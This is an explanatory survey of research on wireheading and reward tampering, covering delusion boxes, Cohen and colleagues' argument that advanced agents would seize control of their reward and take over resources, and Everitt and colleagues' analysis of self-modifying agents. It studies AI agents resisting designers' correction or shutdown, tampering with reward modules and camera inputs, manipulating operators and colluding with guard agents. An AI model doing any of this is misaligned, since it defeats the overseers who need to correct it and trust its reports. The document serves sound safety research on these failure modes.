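The knowledge-seeking agent gains little from using the box, since it can't learn about the inner environment from the output of a program it wrote itself. Ring and Orseau argue that the optimal version of this agent, which plans with full knowledge of the true environment, will not use the box consistently. They expect the version that has to learn its environment to behave similarly.

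The reward-seeking agent can still perceive the world while using the box, because it only has to overwrite its reward and can leave the rest of its observation intact. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace their observations, so they no longer perceive the world.

Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, points out that only the reward-seeking agent closely matches the experiment that gave wireheading its name. In that experiment (Olds and Milner, 1954), a rat pressed a bar that sent current into the reward centre of its brain. An agent without a reward signal has no such centre, but Hibbard thinks the delusion box is a natural way to extend the idea to it.

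Ring and Orseau mostly offer "statements" supported by "arguments" instead of theorems with proofs, though they say they give proofs where possible. In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), Hibbard also notes that the arguments about the box are not complete proofs, despite their formal notation. In one important step, Ring and Orseau assume that the learning agent has already explored enough to give the box whatever probability the argument needs. They make a good case that an agent which knows about such an opportunity will take it, but they don't show how the agent would find out about it.

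### When the environment can rewrite the agent

An agent with a delusion box risks nothing by using it, because nothing can happen to the agent itself. Ring and Orseau remove this protection by storing the agent's code in the inner environment, while an infinitely fast computer outside runs it. At every step the agent proposes its next code, and the environment returns the code that will run. The environment can therefore turn the agent into a program that no longer pursues the original utility function. Ring and Orseau call such an agent mortal.

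For comparison, a survival agent gets utility 1 at each step where its code is still the original and 0 otherwise. Such an agent can become too cautious to learn. Suppose the environment deletes the agent's code for one step whenever it takes a certain action. After enough experience, the agent will never take that action again, so it won't find out if the action later becomes harmless.

Ring and Orseau then argue that, in a simple case, the optimal reward-seeking agent behaves exactly like the optimal survival agent. The code can take only two forms, the original reward-seeking program or a "simpleton" that always does the same thing and sets the box to output 0. The original program sets the box to output 1, so the reward is 1 exactly when the code is the original, just like the survival agent's utility. Both agents also weight future steps in the same way, so the same behaviour is optimal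 for both. The reward-seeking agent still observes the true reward from the inner environment, but that reward no longer affects its utility. The inner environment matters to the agent only because something there might change its code.

This equivalence depends on what the simpleton does. If the replacement program left the box at 1, the rewards would continue, and the reward-seeking agent would have no reason to resist the change. The agent protects its code only as far as its supply of high rewards depends on that code. The argument also covers only agents that know the true environment. Ring and Orseau consider it reasonable to assume that learning agents will behave similarly and should become identical in the limit, but they don't prove it.

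The goal-seeking agent needs real observations to stay safe, but the box replaces them. Ring and Orseau expect it either to pursue its goal in the inner environment or to find a safe state there before using the box, perhaps by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating. The prediction-seeking agent has a similar problem, because looking at the world leads to prediction errors but not looking leaves it unable to notice danger.

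The knowledge-seeking agent also has to keep its code intact, because a simpleton would not choose informative actions. But keeping its code intact does not by itself give it any utility. Ring and Orseau illustrate this with a related agent that seeks surprise. That agent has to be intelligent to be surprised, but being intelligent does not guarantee a surprise at every step.

They conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. Hibbard objects in *Model-based Utility Functions* that the agent's utility function and its weighting of the future are very specialised. He wants a way to avoid self-delusion that works for many kinds of agents people might design. An agent that cares only about learning is of little use to a designer who wants clean rooms or completed tasks.

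### Six points of interference

The delusion box lets an agent alter anything it receives, but it doesn't distinguish between the parts of a real system that the agent might attack. Majha and colleagues identify six:

| What the agent changes | When a reward-maximising agent gains from it |
|---|---|
| The reward signal | Whatever the module takes as input |
| The reward module | Whatever the module takes as input |
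| The observation the agent receives | If the module takes observations as input |
| The function that turns states into observations | If the module takes observations as input |
| The agent's belief about the state of the world | If the module takes beliefs as input |
| The procedure that updates the belief | If the module takes beliefs as input |

The last two rows come from an attempt to remove the incentive in the middle two. A cleaning robot that loses reward for seeing dirt can gain by closing its eyes. If the module scores the robot's beliefs instead, closing its eyes no longer helps, because that does not convince the robot that the dirt has gone. But a robot that can inspect its own memory could overwrite the stored belief, or replace the updating procedure with one that always concludes the room is clean. Majha and colleagues leave open whether exact Bayesian updating would rule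 this out.

The tile experiments cover the first four rows but neither of the belief rows. They use AIXIjs, a free program for experimenting with approximations of AIXI. One of the four tiles came with the program, and the other three were built for the experiments. The agent knows the layout of the grid except for the location of a dispenser, which gives a high reward with a fixed probability. The agent receives a small penalty for moving and a large one for hitting a wall.

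The agent plans by simulating sequences of actions up to a fixed horizon. If reaching the tile takes more steps than this, none of the simulated sequences includes the tile's effect, and the agent acts as if the tile weren't there. This explains why agents with less computing power sometimes missed it. The premise that the agent predicts its rewards can therefore hold to different degrees, and an agent can appear well behaved because it doesn't look far enough ahead.

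Majha and colleagues also propose a definition based on behaviour. Roughly, an agent is "wirehead-vulnerable" if its access to its own internal parts leads it to behave differently from an agent that can affect only the state of the world. They admit that this definition may include some desirable changes, such as an agent improving its own sensors or correcting a mistake in its reward module.

### Two explanations for the same rewards

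An agent in the real world has to work out for itself where its rewards come from. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022), Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argue that a sufficiently advanced agent would discover that it can interfere with the provision of its reward, and would then do so on a very large scale. Cohen explains the argument in the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*.

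He imagines a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the state of the world is. This removes the difficulty of deciding what to reward. But the number still has to reach the agent, so a camera films the display and a program reads the digits and passes them on as the reward. The agent could explain its past rewards in two ways:

- The distal model: the reward equals the number on the box.
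- The proximal model: the reward equals the number the camera sees.

As long as nothing has come between the box and the camera, both models fit the past data equally well, but they imply different plans. The agent should improve the world if the distal model is correct, and control what the camera sees if the proximal model is correct.

The agent can find out which model is right by holding a sheet of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward will match the number on the paper. The test therefore corrects the agent's false belief, and the true belief gives it a reason to interfere. An agent that still believed the distal model would keep trying to improve the world only because it was wrong about its rewards.

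The argument needs six assumptions:

- The agent forms hypotheses about the origin of its reward at least as well as a person would.
- It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it understands the value of information.
- It does not start out thinking the distal model far more plausible than the proximal one.
- Testing the two models costs it little.
- Its actions are varied enough that some plan would give it lasting control over its reward.
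- It is likely to beat less capable opponents, including people, in any contest that it is possible to win.

### Would the agent run the test?

Cohen accepts that a system can become good at some narrow tasks without considering where its reward comes from. His counterexample is a series of unfamiliar video games, each played fifty times. To do well, an agent has to use the first few rounds of each game to work out what brings reward. He expects much economically valuable work to be like this, and the assumption that agents will consider the source of their reward is only as plausible as that expectation.

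The next three assumptions can be put into one calculation. Suppose honest work brings 0.6 per step, the test costs one step's reward, and control of the camera would bring 1 per step from then on. If p is the probability the agent gives to the proximal model, its options are worth:

```
don't test:   0.6 / (1−γ)
test:         γ · [ p·1 + (1−p)·0.6 ] / (1−γ)
```

Testing is better if p is greater than 1.5·(1−γ)/γ. This threshold is 17 per cent at γ = 0.9 and about 1.5 per cent at γ = 0.99. An agent that cares only about the current step and the next one never tests, because it would give up 0.6 now for a gain of at most 0.4.

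Cohen uses chess as an example where p is too low. "I get reward for winning" is far simpler than a theory in which the agent is on Earth and a computer there is simulating a chess game and judging the result. A rational agent would not spend any time on the second theory, which would also be hard to test through chess moves. An agent whose work already requires it to understand cameras and computers needs much less additional complexity to reach the proximal model. A more patient agent can also find it worthwhile to test a more complex theory. In AIXI's prior, each additional bit halves a hypothesis's weight, and in the formula above, halving 1 − γ roughly halves the probability at which testing becomes worthwhile.

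One of the interviewers suggests covering the camera a few times during training and telling the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen replies that someone has to send the agent this message, for instance by pressing a button. The agent's observations then still fit a slightly longer proximal model, in which the reward is what the camera sees unless someone has pressed the button. He does not rule out that enough complications of this kind could make an agent ignore the proximal model, and would like people to investigate this.

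Cohen has also designed an agent that violates the assumption about rational planning. It considers several plausible models of the world and judges each plan by the model that predicts the least reward for it. He intended this agent to be safer, but expects ordinary progress in reinforcement learning to produce agents that do value information.

### From covering a camera to taking over

An agent that has confirmed the proximal model could tape paper over the camera, or edit the memory cell that holds its reward. Cohen argues that this is a poor plan for an agent with a long horizon, because people would notice and switch it off. To keep its rewards high, it also has to stop people from intervening. The agent will keep using more resources as long as they raise the probability of permanent maximum reward, even if only from 1 − 10⁻⁶ to 1 − 10⁻⁷. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could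 present a serious danger to humans* describes the outcome as a competition for resources such as energy, in which the agent leaves none for people to grow food.

This part of the argument is more speculative than the part about the test. It assumes that a plan for taking control exists and that the agent can find it and carry it out against resistance. Cohen doubts that the conclusion extends to moderately advanced agents, since an agent that cannot take over would lose reward by doing anything that looks bad. If he is right, good behaviour from a weaker agent under supervision is poor evidence of how a stronger one would behave. His reasoning also assumes that people notice the interference. If they don't, a weak agent may gain a lot of reward from a small fraud.

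A natural defence against a reward-maximising agent is to have other advanced agents guard it. Cohen replies that if the guards also maximise reward, the stronger agent can offer to secure maximum reward for all of them forever, and they have no reason to refuse. This argument applies only to guards that maximise reward. One of the interviewers proposes giving a guard the opposite goal, keeping the first agent's reward at zero. Cohen thinks this would be unstable, because either side might gain an advantage at any time.

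Limiting the agent's horizon blocks the argument at an earlier step, because an agent that maximises reward over the next hour probably can't take over the world in that time. But Cohen warns that if a clock ends the hour, the agent might break the clock, so the relevant time is how long it would take to do that.

### An agent outside its environment

Some of these arguments use AIXI or other dualistic agents, which are modelled as separate from their environment. In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Demski and Garrabrant note that such agents tend not to model themselves. One might therefore object that a dualistic agent will never represent its own reward module, so it cannot predict what would happen if it interfered with that module.

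Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, explain that if a computer program can simulate the world, one of AIXI's hypotheses is "I receive reward according to which key is pressed on a certain computer". Because this hypothesis is true, they expect it to dominate AIXI's beliefs eventually. If AIXI could then take over the world and control the key, it would find a plan to do so and carry it out.

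The hypothesis describes a keyboard, a computer and the people around them, so it doesn't need to describe AIXI's own reasoning. The objection is stronger against plans that involve the agent's own program. AIXI can't contain an exact model of its policy, so it may badly mispredict what happens if something rewrites that policy. A reward module stored on the same machine is an intermediate case, because a hypothesis can include a memory cell as one more object that affects the percepts without describing the program that chooses the actions.

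However, the true hypothesis may not come to dominate, because Bayes' rule does not change the relative weight of two hypotheses that have predicted every percept equally well. AIXI's belief shifts from the distal to the proximal model only after a deliberate test or an accident makes their predictions differ.

Cohen and colleagues use the agent's ability to model its reward in the design of a safer agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence). BoMAI runs in a sealed room with a human operator and maximises only the reward of the current episode. The episode ends when the operator leaves the room, so by the time BoMAI's actions can affect the outside world, it has already received all the reward it maximises. They prove, under a formal assumption for which they offer empirical support, that BoMAI eventually learns that changing the outside world cannot increase its reward. It then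 has no incentive to seek power there.

Like AIXI, BoMAI needs far too much computation to run in practice. It also still maximises reward inside the room, where it can influence the operator who gives the rewards. Cohen acknowledges in the interview that such an agent might manipulate the operator into rewarding false answers. He considers this bad but not a disaster, because the agent would have no reason to influence what the operator does after leaving the room.

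## Agents that judge the future by their present utility function

A sealed room limits what a reward-maximising agent can do to its rewards, but it doesn't change what the agent pursues. A designer can change that by having the agent score every plan with its current utility function, even plans that would change that function. In the work example, this lowered the value of rewriting the module from 10 to 0.6.

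Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that any sufficiently intelligent system will try to preserve its goals, because it is more likely to achieve them if its future self still pursues them. In 2016, Everitt and colleagues formalized this argument in terms of histories and utility functions and looked for cases where it fails. They found that whether it holds depends on two details of the value function: which utility function the agent uses to score the future, and whether the agent foresees that a changed version of itself will act differently.

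### An action that also selects the next utility function

In the basic model, an action affects only the environment. Everitt and colleagues split each action into two parts:

```
a_t = (w_t, u_{t+1})
```

Here w_t is what the agent does in the world, such as moving a motor, and u_{t+1} is the utility function it will have at the next step. An agent that does not modify itself chooses u_{t+1} = u_t. At every step the agent follows a policy that is optimal for its utility function at that step, so changing the utility function usually changes the agent's behaviour.

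An agent can modify itself in this sense without programming. Everitt and colleagues' examples include a Mars rover that damages its computer by driving into a rock and a humanoid robot that plugs itself into a terminal to patch its code. Ordinary learning doesn't count, however much the agent's behaviour changes, because a learning algorithm follows one fixed rule that maps histories to actions.

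In another version of the model, the agent's action directly determines its next policy. This gives the agent hardly any extra freedom, since every policy is optimal for some utility function. For any given policy, one such function is 1 if the agent's latest action is the one the policy prescribes, and 0 otherwise.

The model assumes that the agent can make any modification at any step and knows what each one will do. Real agents are less powerful, but the assumption makes a safety result stronger, because an agent with fewer options has fewer ways to go wrong.

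The model also assumes that neither the agent's belief nor its utility functions depend on the record of past modifications. Changing the utility function is therefore neither good nor bad in itself, and it doesn't directly affect the next percept. A designer could instead write a utility function that penalizes every modification, but some modifications are useful, such as a rewrite that computes the same actions faster. It would be hard to write a function that allows only the useful ones.

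### Hedonistic, ignorant and realistic agents

Suppose an agent has the utility function u and the policy π, and is considering an action a that would install the utility function u′. Under u′ it would follow the policy π′. The three agents value this action differently, where E is the expectation over the next percept e by the agent's belief:

```
hedonistic:   Q(h a) = E[ u′(h a e) + γ·V(h a e; π)  ]
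ignorant:     Q(h a) = E[ u(h a e)  + γ·V(h a e; π)  ]
realistic:    Q(h a) = E[ u(h a e)  + γ·V(h a e; π′) ]
```

The last term is the value of continuing under the policy named after the semicolon, computed by the same rule. The ignorant and realistic agents keep u for every later step of the calculation. The hedonistic agent scores each later step with whatever function the action at that step installs, so it aims to be satisfied at every moment by the standards it will have then.

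The work example fits this model if the utility function is the current module. Rewriting the module replaces that function with one that gives 1 to every step.

| Agent | Scores a future step with | Expects later actions to follow | Value of working | Value of rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The utility function in force then | Its present policy | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | Its present utility function | Its present policy | 6 | 6 |
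| Realistic | Its present utility function | The policy in force then | 6 | 0.6 |

Everitt and colleagues measure an agent's performance by its original utility function u_1, including the actual effects of its modifications on its later behaviour. An agent that works on the step when it rewrites itself and then idles forever has a performance of 0.6, whatever value it had calculated beforehand.

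### Why a hedonistic agent rewrites itself

By Theorem 14 of the 2016 paper, a hedonistic agent can do no better than install, at every step, the utility function that gives 1 to everything. No utility exceeds 1, so no policy can be worth more than 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ). An agent that always installs this function reaches that maximum, whatever it does in the world.

Everitt and colleagues note that the theorem holds even for a hedonistic agent that correctly predicts what it will do under its later policies, because its later actions don't change the total once every history scores 1.

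Their example is a generally intelligent agent that plays chess through a text interface. It submits moves such as "Knight F3" and receives a description of the game and a reward between 0 and 1, which serves as its initial utility. The designer wants it to find good moves. But the agent discovers a bug in the interface that lets it submit a command to set its utility function to the constant 1. A hedonistic agent submits the command and then values winning and losing equally.

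It is less clear what the agent does next. In the worst case, Everitt and colleagues expect it to care only about surviving to enjoy its deluded utility, which could make it hard to stop. In a milder case, it doesn't care whether anyone shuts it down. They leave the exact conditions open, but much depends on how the agent values a future in which it no longer runs. It has a reason to prevent shutdown if every step afterward counts as utility 0, but not if the constant function still gives those steps 1.

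### Why an ignorant agent is indifferent

Theorem 15 applies to policies that ignore the record of past modifications. If two such policies act identically in the world but install different successors at some step, they have the same value for an ignorant agent. The agent calculates its later actions from its present policy, so the successor doesn't affect the calculation, and the percepts and utilities don't depend on the modification either.

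In the work example, the ignorant agent expects to complete a task with probability 0.6 on the current step and to keep working afterwards. It calculates a value of 0.6 + 0.9 × 6 = 6, with or without the rewrite.

This indifference can make the agent perform badly. Suppose the agent works at every step but also tosses a coin to decide whether to rewrite itself, and idles forever once it has. Its true performance W satisfies W = 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.5 × W, so W is about 1.09, but the agent calculates a value of 6 at every step until it rewrites itself. It also has no reason to avoid a modification that comes with a small benefit. For example, it will damage its own circuits if that is the quickest way to finish a task.

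Agents modelled as separate from their environment, such as AIXI, are typically ignorant in this sense. A more accurate model of the world wouldn't necessarily fix this, because the problem is in the value function. Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent could know all about self-modification and still maximise the ignorant value function.

### Why a realistic agent makes only harmless changes

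By Theorem 16, if an agent's first policy is optimal by the realistic value function, then every action it later takes is exactly as good by u_1 as the action that policy would have taken, whatever percepts arrive.

The proof is by induction. The first action is optimal by assumption. Suppose the agent acts optimally at step t but considers installing a new policy that would make it act suboptimally after some percept e. If it took the same action in the world but kept the first policy, it would do better after e and no worse after any other percept. Since the agent's belief gives every percept a positive probability, keeping the first policy has higher expected value. The agent therefore doesn't install the new policy, and it still acts optimally at step t+1.

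A realistic chess agent can find the same bug and leave it alone. It predicts that a future self with constant utility would be satisfied with any move and would win fewer games, which is a worse outcome according to its present utility function.

To make this prediction, the agent has to treat its future self's behaviour as partly determined by its present actions. *Robust Delegation* (2018), part of a Machine Intelligence Research Institute series on agents that belong to the world they act in, makes the related point that such an agent's future self is just another part of its environment. Keeping its own goals stable is therefore not deeply different from building a successor that shares them.

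The theorem covers only the actions the agent actually takes. A realistic agent may install a policy that would behave badly after some action the agent never chooses. Everitt and colleagues say this should never affect its actual behaviour, which is true inside the model. In a physical agent, however, a hardware fault might cause an action the agent didn't choose, and the bad behaviour could follow.

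Everitt and colleagues call the good performance of realistic agents "nearly tautological". They measure performance by expected u_1-utility, taking later changes of policy into account, and the value function that realistic agents maximise computes the same quantity. The theorem is more useful as a specification of which value function to use than as a prediction. Theorems 14 and 15 show what goes wrong with two formulas that look almost the same as the realistic one. The theorem about realistic agents doesn't show that u_1 is a good utility function, or that a trained system will compute its plans this way.

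### Hibbard's earlier result

In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard had already proved that an agent of the realistic kind need not modify itself. His agent has a policy π* that returns an action and the policy to use next. After every history, π* picks the pair with the highest value by the present utility function. His Proposition 4 states that π* always picks itself as the next policy, under three assumptions:

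- The discount factor γ is constant.
- The environment can neither read nor change the agent's program.
- The agent changes its policy only for a strict improvement.

Hibbard proves this by contradiction. Suppose that after some history, switching to a policy π′ would be strictly better than keeping π*. Then π′ must be strictly better after at least one possible observation. The history up to that point has the same utility under both policies, so the advantage must come from the action and next policy that π′ picks there. But π* picks the best available pair after every history, so π′ cannot pick a better one.

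Because of the assumption about strict improvement, Hibbard's agent keeps π* whenever doing so ties for the highest value. He considers this reasonable, since an agent has no reason to change itself for no gain. But it means he has shown only that some optimal policy never modifies itself. His proposition doesn't cover any optimal policies that break ties differently.

Theorem 16 covers all optimal policies. A realistic agent may break ties in any way, and any new policy it adopts will perform as well as the old one, judged by u_1. The agent may still rewrite its code, so Everitt and colleagues describe these policies as "essentially" non-modifying. They also observe that Hibbard's statement holds for ignorant agents. An ignorant agent never sees any gain in a modification, so under his rule it never makes one. In the work example, the rule raises the performance of the coin-tossing ignorant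 agent from 1.09 to 6, although the agent still does not know what rewriting itself would do.

Hibbard argues that the proposition doesn't prevent an agent from improving its beliefs. The agent improves its predictions by looking back at its history, and the standard framework already includes this kind of learning. It can't assess a better prediction model by looking ahead, because it would have to use its existing model to do so. The agent may also have reason to add computing power or better sensors, which leave its utility function unchanged.

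Hibbard accepts that the proposition may not hold for physical machines, because an agent may make a mistake or fail to stop other agents from corrupting its program.

### Keeping the utility function and rewriting the module

A realistic agent can still tamper with its rewards. Suppose its utility function is "the reward I receive", and it judges every future by this function. It won't replace the function with a constant, and Theorem 16 applies to it. But rewriting the reward module raises its rewards without changing the function, so in the work example this agent still rewrites the module.

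Everitt and colleagues make the same point about the chess agent. Their result shows that the agent won't change its utility function, but not that it will leave the chess program alone. An altered program could report a high reward for a lost game, and the agent's utility function would count that reward.

An agent that uses its reward module's current rule to score future histories, so that u_t(h_k) = R_t(h_k), has no incentive to change the module. People informally call this an observation-utility agent. It can foresee that a replacement module would return a million, yet give that future a low score under the current rule. However, it can still have a reason to falsify its observations.

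In the same discussions, the "easy problem" of wireheading is the incentive to change the module, and the "hard problem" is an agent manipulating the feedback from which it learns its goal.

### Optimising the current reward function

Everitt and colleagues work out this design in detail in the 2019 version of *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, where they call it current-RF optimisation. In that version's grid of rocks and diamonds, the reward function is initially correct, giving +1 for each diamond in the goal area and −1 for each rock. With one diamond there, the reward is 1 per step. If the agent steps on a tile that changes the value of rocks to +1 and then pushes in a rock, the reward rises to 2. An agent that uses its current function values that outcome at 1 − 1 = 0, so it has no reason to bring in the rock.

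They draw the agent's decisions as a causal influence diagram, which shows what affects what. An agent may have an incentive to tamper with something if a chain of causes leads from one of its actions, through that thing, to a quantity it is trying to maximise. For a reward-maximising agent, with Θ_2 for the module's numbers at step 2, one such chain is:

```
action at step 1  →  Θ_2  →  reward at step 2
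```

With current-RF optimisation, the step-1 agent scores every later step with Θ_1, so Θ_2 has no direct effect on its score.

The agent needs what Everitt and colleagues call query access to its reward function, which means it can find out what reward a state would bring without going there. This is often feasible, because the reward function is usually a program that can run on an imagined state as well as a real one. But the program has to work with the agent's representation of states. A designer could train the reward function on that representation, or define it on observations.

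An agent that plans with a model of the world can still learn to seek tampered rewards, because many such agents also learn a model of their rewards from the rewards they receive. Suppose such an agent walks over the tile by accident a few times and then receives reward for a rock. A good learned model will predict that stepping on the tile leads to reward, and the agent will start to prefer plans that include it. The designer's original rule would not produce this prediction, because it doesn't change when the agent encounters tampered rewards.

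The design also assumes that the module's current setting doesn't itself affect the rest of the world. The 2019 paper mentions an exception from open-source game theory, which studies agents that can read each other's code. Such an agent may need to change its goals to get a good contract. Suppose a supplier offers a tool that raises the chance of completing a task from 0.6 to 0.9, but deals only with agents whose utility function gives weight to paying their bills. If paying lowers utility by 0.1 per step under the original function, then amending the function is worth 0.8/(1 − 0.9) = 8 by that original function, compared with 6 for leaving it alone. A realistic agent would amend it, because it preserves its goals only as long as that is the best way to achieve them.

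### Heeding or ignoring a later change of goal

An agent that uses its current reward function can act inconsistently over time. Suppose the function rewards both rocks and diamonds until some step, and only diamonds after that. The agent may spend the early steps pushing rocks into the goal area and the later steps pushing them out to make room. Everitt and colleagues call this time-inconsistency (TI) and distinguish two ways of dealing with it.

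A TI-aware agent plans around its own later changes of goal. It first works out what it would do at the final step, in every state and under every setting of the reward function. It then uses these answers to find its best action at the step before, and so on back to the present. The TI-aware agent matches the realistic agent of the 2016 paper.

A TI-unaware, or ignorant, agent picks the best plan according to its current utility function and assumes that it will carry the plan out. Its calculation is simpler, but it can fail even when nobody tampers with anything. Suppose a two-day project is worth 10 if finished and nothing otherwise, while a small job today is worth 1. Overnight, the designer will change the agent's goal so that it no longer values the project. The TI-unaware agent starts the project, doesn't finish it and gets 0, while the TI-aware agent anticipates the change and does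 the small job instead.

The TI-aware agent also has a reason to influence its future reward function. The diagram for this agent contains the chain:

```
action at step 1  →  Θ_2  →  action at step 2  →  state at step 3  →  score by Θ_1
```

The agent wants Θ_2 to be the same as Θ_1, so that its next action serves its present goal. It doesn't gain by making Θ_2 more generous. The diagram represents Omohundro's argument. For the TI-unaware agent, the chain breaks at the second arrow, because the agent believes that its next action will follow Θ_1 whatever happens to Θ_2.

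Whether an agent is TI-aware or TI-unaware may depend on its learning algorithm. Everitt and colleagues, citing work by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong, suggest that SARSA may naturally produce TI-aware agents and Q-learning TI-unaware ones. SARSA estimates an action's value from what the agent actually does next, while Q-learning assumes that the agent will next take the action it currently estimates to be best. An agent that learns about the world may also become TI-aware without anyone intending it, since the TI-aware view is the accurate one.

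### Resistance to correction

A realistic agent protects its utility function even if the function is wrong. Suppose u_1 gives 1 for each completed task of a certain kind, but the designer realises that the agent should be doing another kind and is about to install the right function. If she succeeds, the agent will stop doing the tasks that u_1 counts, and its future will be worth 0 by u_1. If the agent prevents the correction, its future is worth 6. Even if this takes twenty steps in which the agent completes no tasks, the result is worth 6 × 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.73, which is still more than 0.

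The incentive is weaker if the old and new goals overlap. If the corrected agent would still complete 0.3 of the old tasks per step, accepting the correction has a value of 3 under u_1. The agent would then spend at most six steps preventing it.

The agent uses u_1 to judge any change to u_1, whether tampering or correction, so the calculation that protects it from wireheading also makes it resist its designer. Hibbard assumes that nothing outside the agent can change its program, which excludes the designer. Everitt and colleagues likewise consider only changes the agent makes to itself, but they acknowledge that their realistic agent will resist if its designers want to correct a mistaken u_1.

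A realistic agent, which judges the future by its present utility function, may remove a designer's requirement that it explore by taking random actions now and then. If exploration makes it idle on a tenth of its steps, its future is worth 5.4, and it can raise this to 6 by installing a successor that never explores. A realistic agent will also want to stop learning its goal if learning means replacing one utility function with the next.

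Armstrong (2015) explains in *Motivated Value Selection* that learning values differs from learning facts because an agent already has values when it starts to learn new ones. Those existing values can affect how willing it is to learn and how likely it is to manipulate the process. Armstrong states that the problem can be fully solved for agents that hold a probability distribution over utility functions, though he grants that this requirement may be too restrictive for agents in general.

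Nate Soares and others introduced the term corrigible in 2015 for an agent that cooperates with attempts to correct it. In the 2019 paper, Everitt and colleagues adapt this definition and distinguish two levels of corrigibility. A weakly corrigible agent has no incentive to prevent the user from updating its objective. A strongly corrigible agent also has an incentive to preserve the user's ability to do so, for instance by repairing a broken communication channel, and it avoids hard-to-reverse changes that the user might plausibly object to later.

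The TI-unaware agent is weakly corrigible, because it values its future at 6 whether or not the designer installs a new function, and spending even one step on stopping her would lower this to 5.4. But it is not strongly corrigible. Everitt and colleagues imagine an agent that is rewarded for each diamond and can start a diamond-making process that nobody can stop. The agent can predict that its user wants only a million diamonds and will change the reward function when they exist. It starts the process anyway, because its current function rewards every further diamond, and the process continues after the user has corrected the agent.

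The TI-unaware agent also fails to protect itself against accidents. In the grid, it will walk across the tiles that reverse its goal if they lie on the shortest path. The designer could penalise stepping on the tiles, but Everitt and colleagues consider it an open question whether anyone can write such penalties reliably for a complicated environment, and they suggest that experiments may be the best way to answer it.

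Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent can combine the two kinds of planning by ignoring changes to some of its parts and planning around changes to others. A designer might try to make the agent ignore changes that arrive through an official update channel and guard against all others. The agent would then accept a malicious update through that channel as readily as a correction. In general, an agent can both accept correction and protect itself only if it can recognise which changes come from its user.

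### Compensating an agent for a change of goal

Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rourke, among others, have worked on indifference methods, which aim to leave an agent with no reason to cause or prevent a change in its utility function. The TI-unaware agent gets there by planning as if its goal would never change. Another way is to let the agent foresee the change and compensate it. When the designer replaces u with v, the agent's total gains a constant:

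```
c = V_u(no correction) − V_v(after correction)
```

Suppose the agent's future is worth 6 by u if nobody corrects it. After the correction it will be less good at its new task, so its future will be worth 4 by v. The constant c is then 2, which brings the total value of the corrected future to 6 as well. Preventing the correction would take a step of work and reduce the value to 5.4, so the agent allows the correction. From then on c is fixed, so the agent pursues only v.

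The method depends on getting c right. If c is 3, the corrected future is worth 7, and the agent will give up a step of work to provoke a correction, since 0.9 × 7 = 6.3. If c is 1, the corrected future is worth 5, and the agent will give up a step to prevent a correction. The two values in the formula are estimates of long and different futures, so errors of this size seem hard to rule out.

Even with the right constant, the agent is only indifferent to having its utility function changed. If the update channel breaks, repairing it takes a step of work and gains the agent nothing. If a thief is about to install his own utility function and the agent would receive the same compensation, it has no reason to stop him. Compensation therefore achieves weak corrigibility but gives the agent no reason to help with its own correction.

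### A part of the agent that chases high ratings

The theorems treat the agent as a single maximiser, but a real system has parts. One part might suggest plans, another predict their outcomes, a third rate the outcomes with the present utility function, and a fourth pick a plan. If the part that picks is a simple comparison, it simply takes the plan with the highest rating. But if it is a learned system that becomes far more capable than the other parts, it might learn to pursue high ratings for their own sake. It could then choose actions that rewire the rating part or make it give higher ratings in future. The whole system would behave like a hedonistic agent, even though its designer had specified a realistic value function.

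Whether this happens depends on how the designer trains the part that picks. If training scores each decision only by the rating its plan receives at the time, influencing later ratings brings no advantage, however hard it is to find a good plan. In the work example, the part that picks would compare 6 for working with 0.6 for rewriting. The danger arises if training credits it with the ratings of all later steps. It would then compare 6 with 10, and the rating part would have become its reward module.

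The same reasoning applies to a prediction part that could use more computing power. As long as it only makes predictions about the plans it receives, any plan to acquire more hardware still needs a good rating before the system acts on it. This gives some protection, depending on how good the ratings are. A part that searches very hard for highly rated plans may also find plans that the present utility function rates too highly.

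## What the utility function is defined over: observations, beliefs or the world

Keeping a utility function intact doesn't protect its input, so the realistic chess agent of Everitt and colleagues may still alter the program that reports the game. Whether an agent gains from such a change depends on whether its utility function is defined over its observations, its beliefs about the world, or the world itself.

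### Utility over observations

If utility depends only on observations, two histories with the same observations have the same utility, whatever caused them. A false report of checkmate counts as much as a true one, even if the agent knows the report is false, because its utility function doesn't take that knowledge as input.

Everitt and Hutter imagine a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver that lets it appear to be at its destination without going there. In another of their examples, a factory robot puts up coloured tape in a pattern that its reward function scores as a finished task.

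The work example shows the size of the incentive. Suppose a camera films the agent's workbench, and utility is 1 for each step on which the picture shows a newly completed task. Honest work gives a total utility of 6, as before, but the agent can get 10 by taping a photograph of a completed task over the lens and idling.

A utility function over whole histories can avoid this, because a history also records the agent's actions. The designer could give utility 0 to every history in which the agent tapes over the lens. But the agent might then breathe on the lens or move the camera, so the designer would have to anticipate every such trick.

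Everitt and colleagues show in their 2021 paper that a suitable function of the history always exists if some deterministic policy reliably does the task. The function gives reward only as long as the agent has followed exactly that policy. They admit this is impractical, since a designer who knew the policy could program it directly. Designers need a function that detects a completed task however the agent completed it.

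### The causal path behind input tampering

The 2021 paper analyses input tampering with the same kind of causal diagram as tampering with the reward function. The observation depends on the state S_t and on a second variable, Θᴼ_t, which describes how features of the state that matter for the task show up in the observation:

```
o_t = O(S_t; Θᴼ_t)
```

Some variation in Θᴼ is normal, since the agent sees different things when it turns its head. The agent tampers with its input when it pushes the relationship between task-relevant features and its observations outside the range the designer intended. The definition refers to task-relevant features because an agent can tamper with its input without changing how the camera works. If it puts a photograph in front of the lens, the camera still shows whatever is in front of it, but the picture no longer depends on the workbench.

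The incentive comes from this path:

```
action at step 1  →  Θᴼ_2  →  observation at step 2  →  reward at step 2
```

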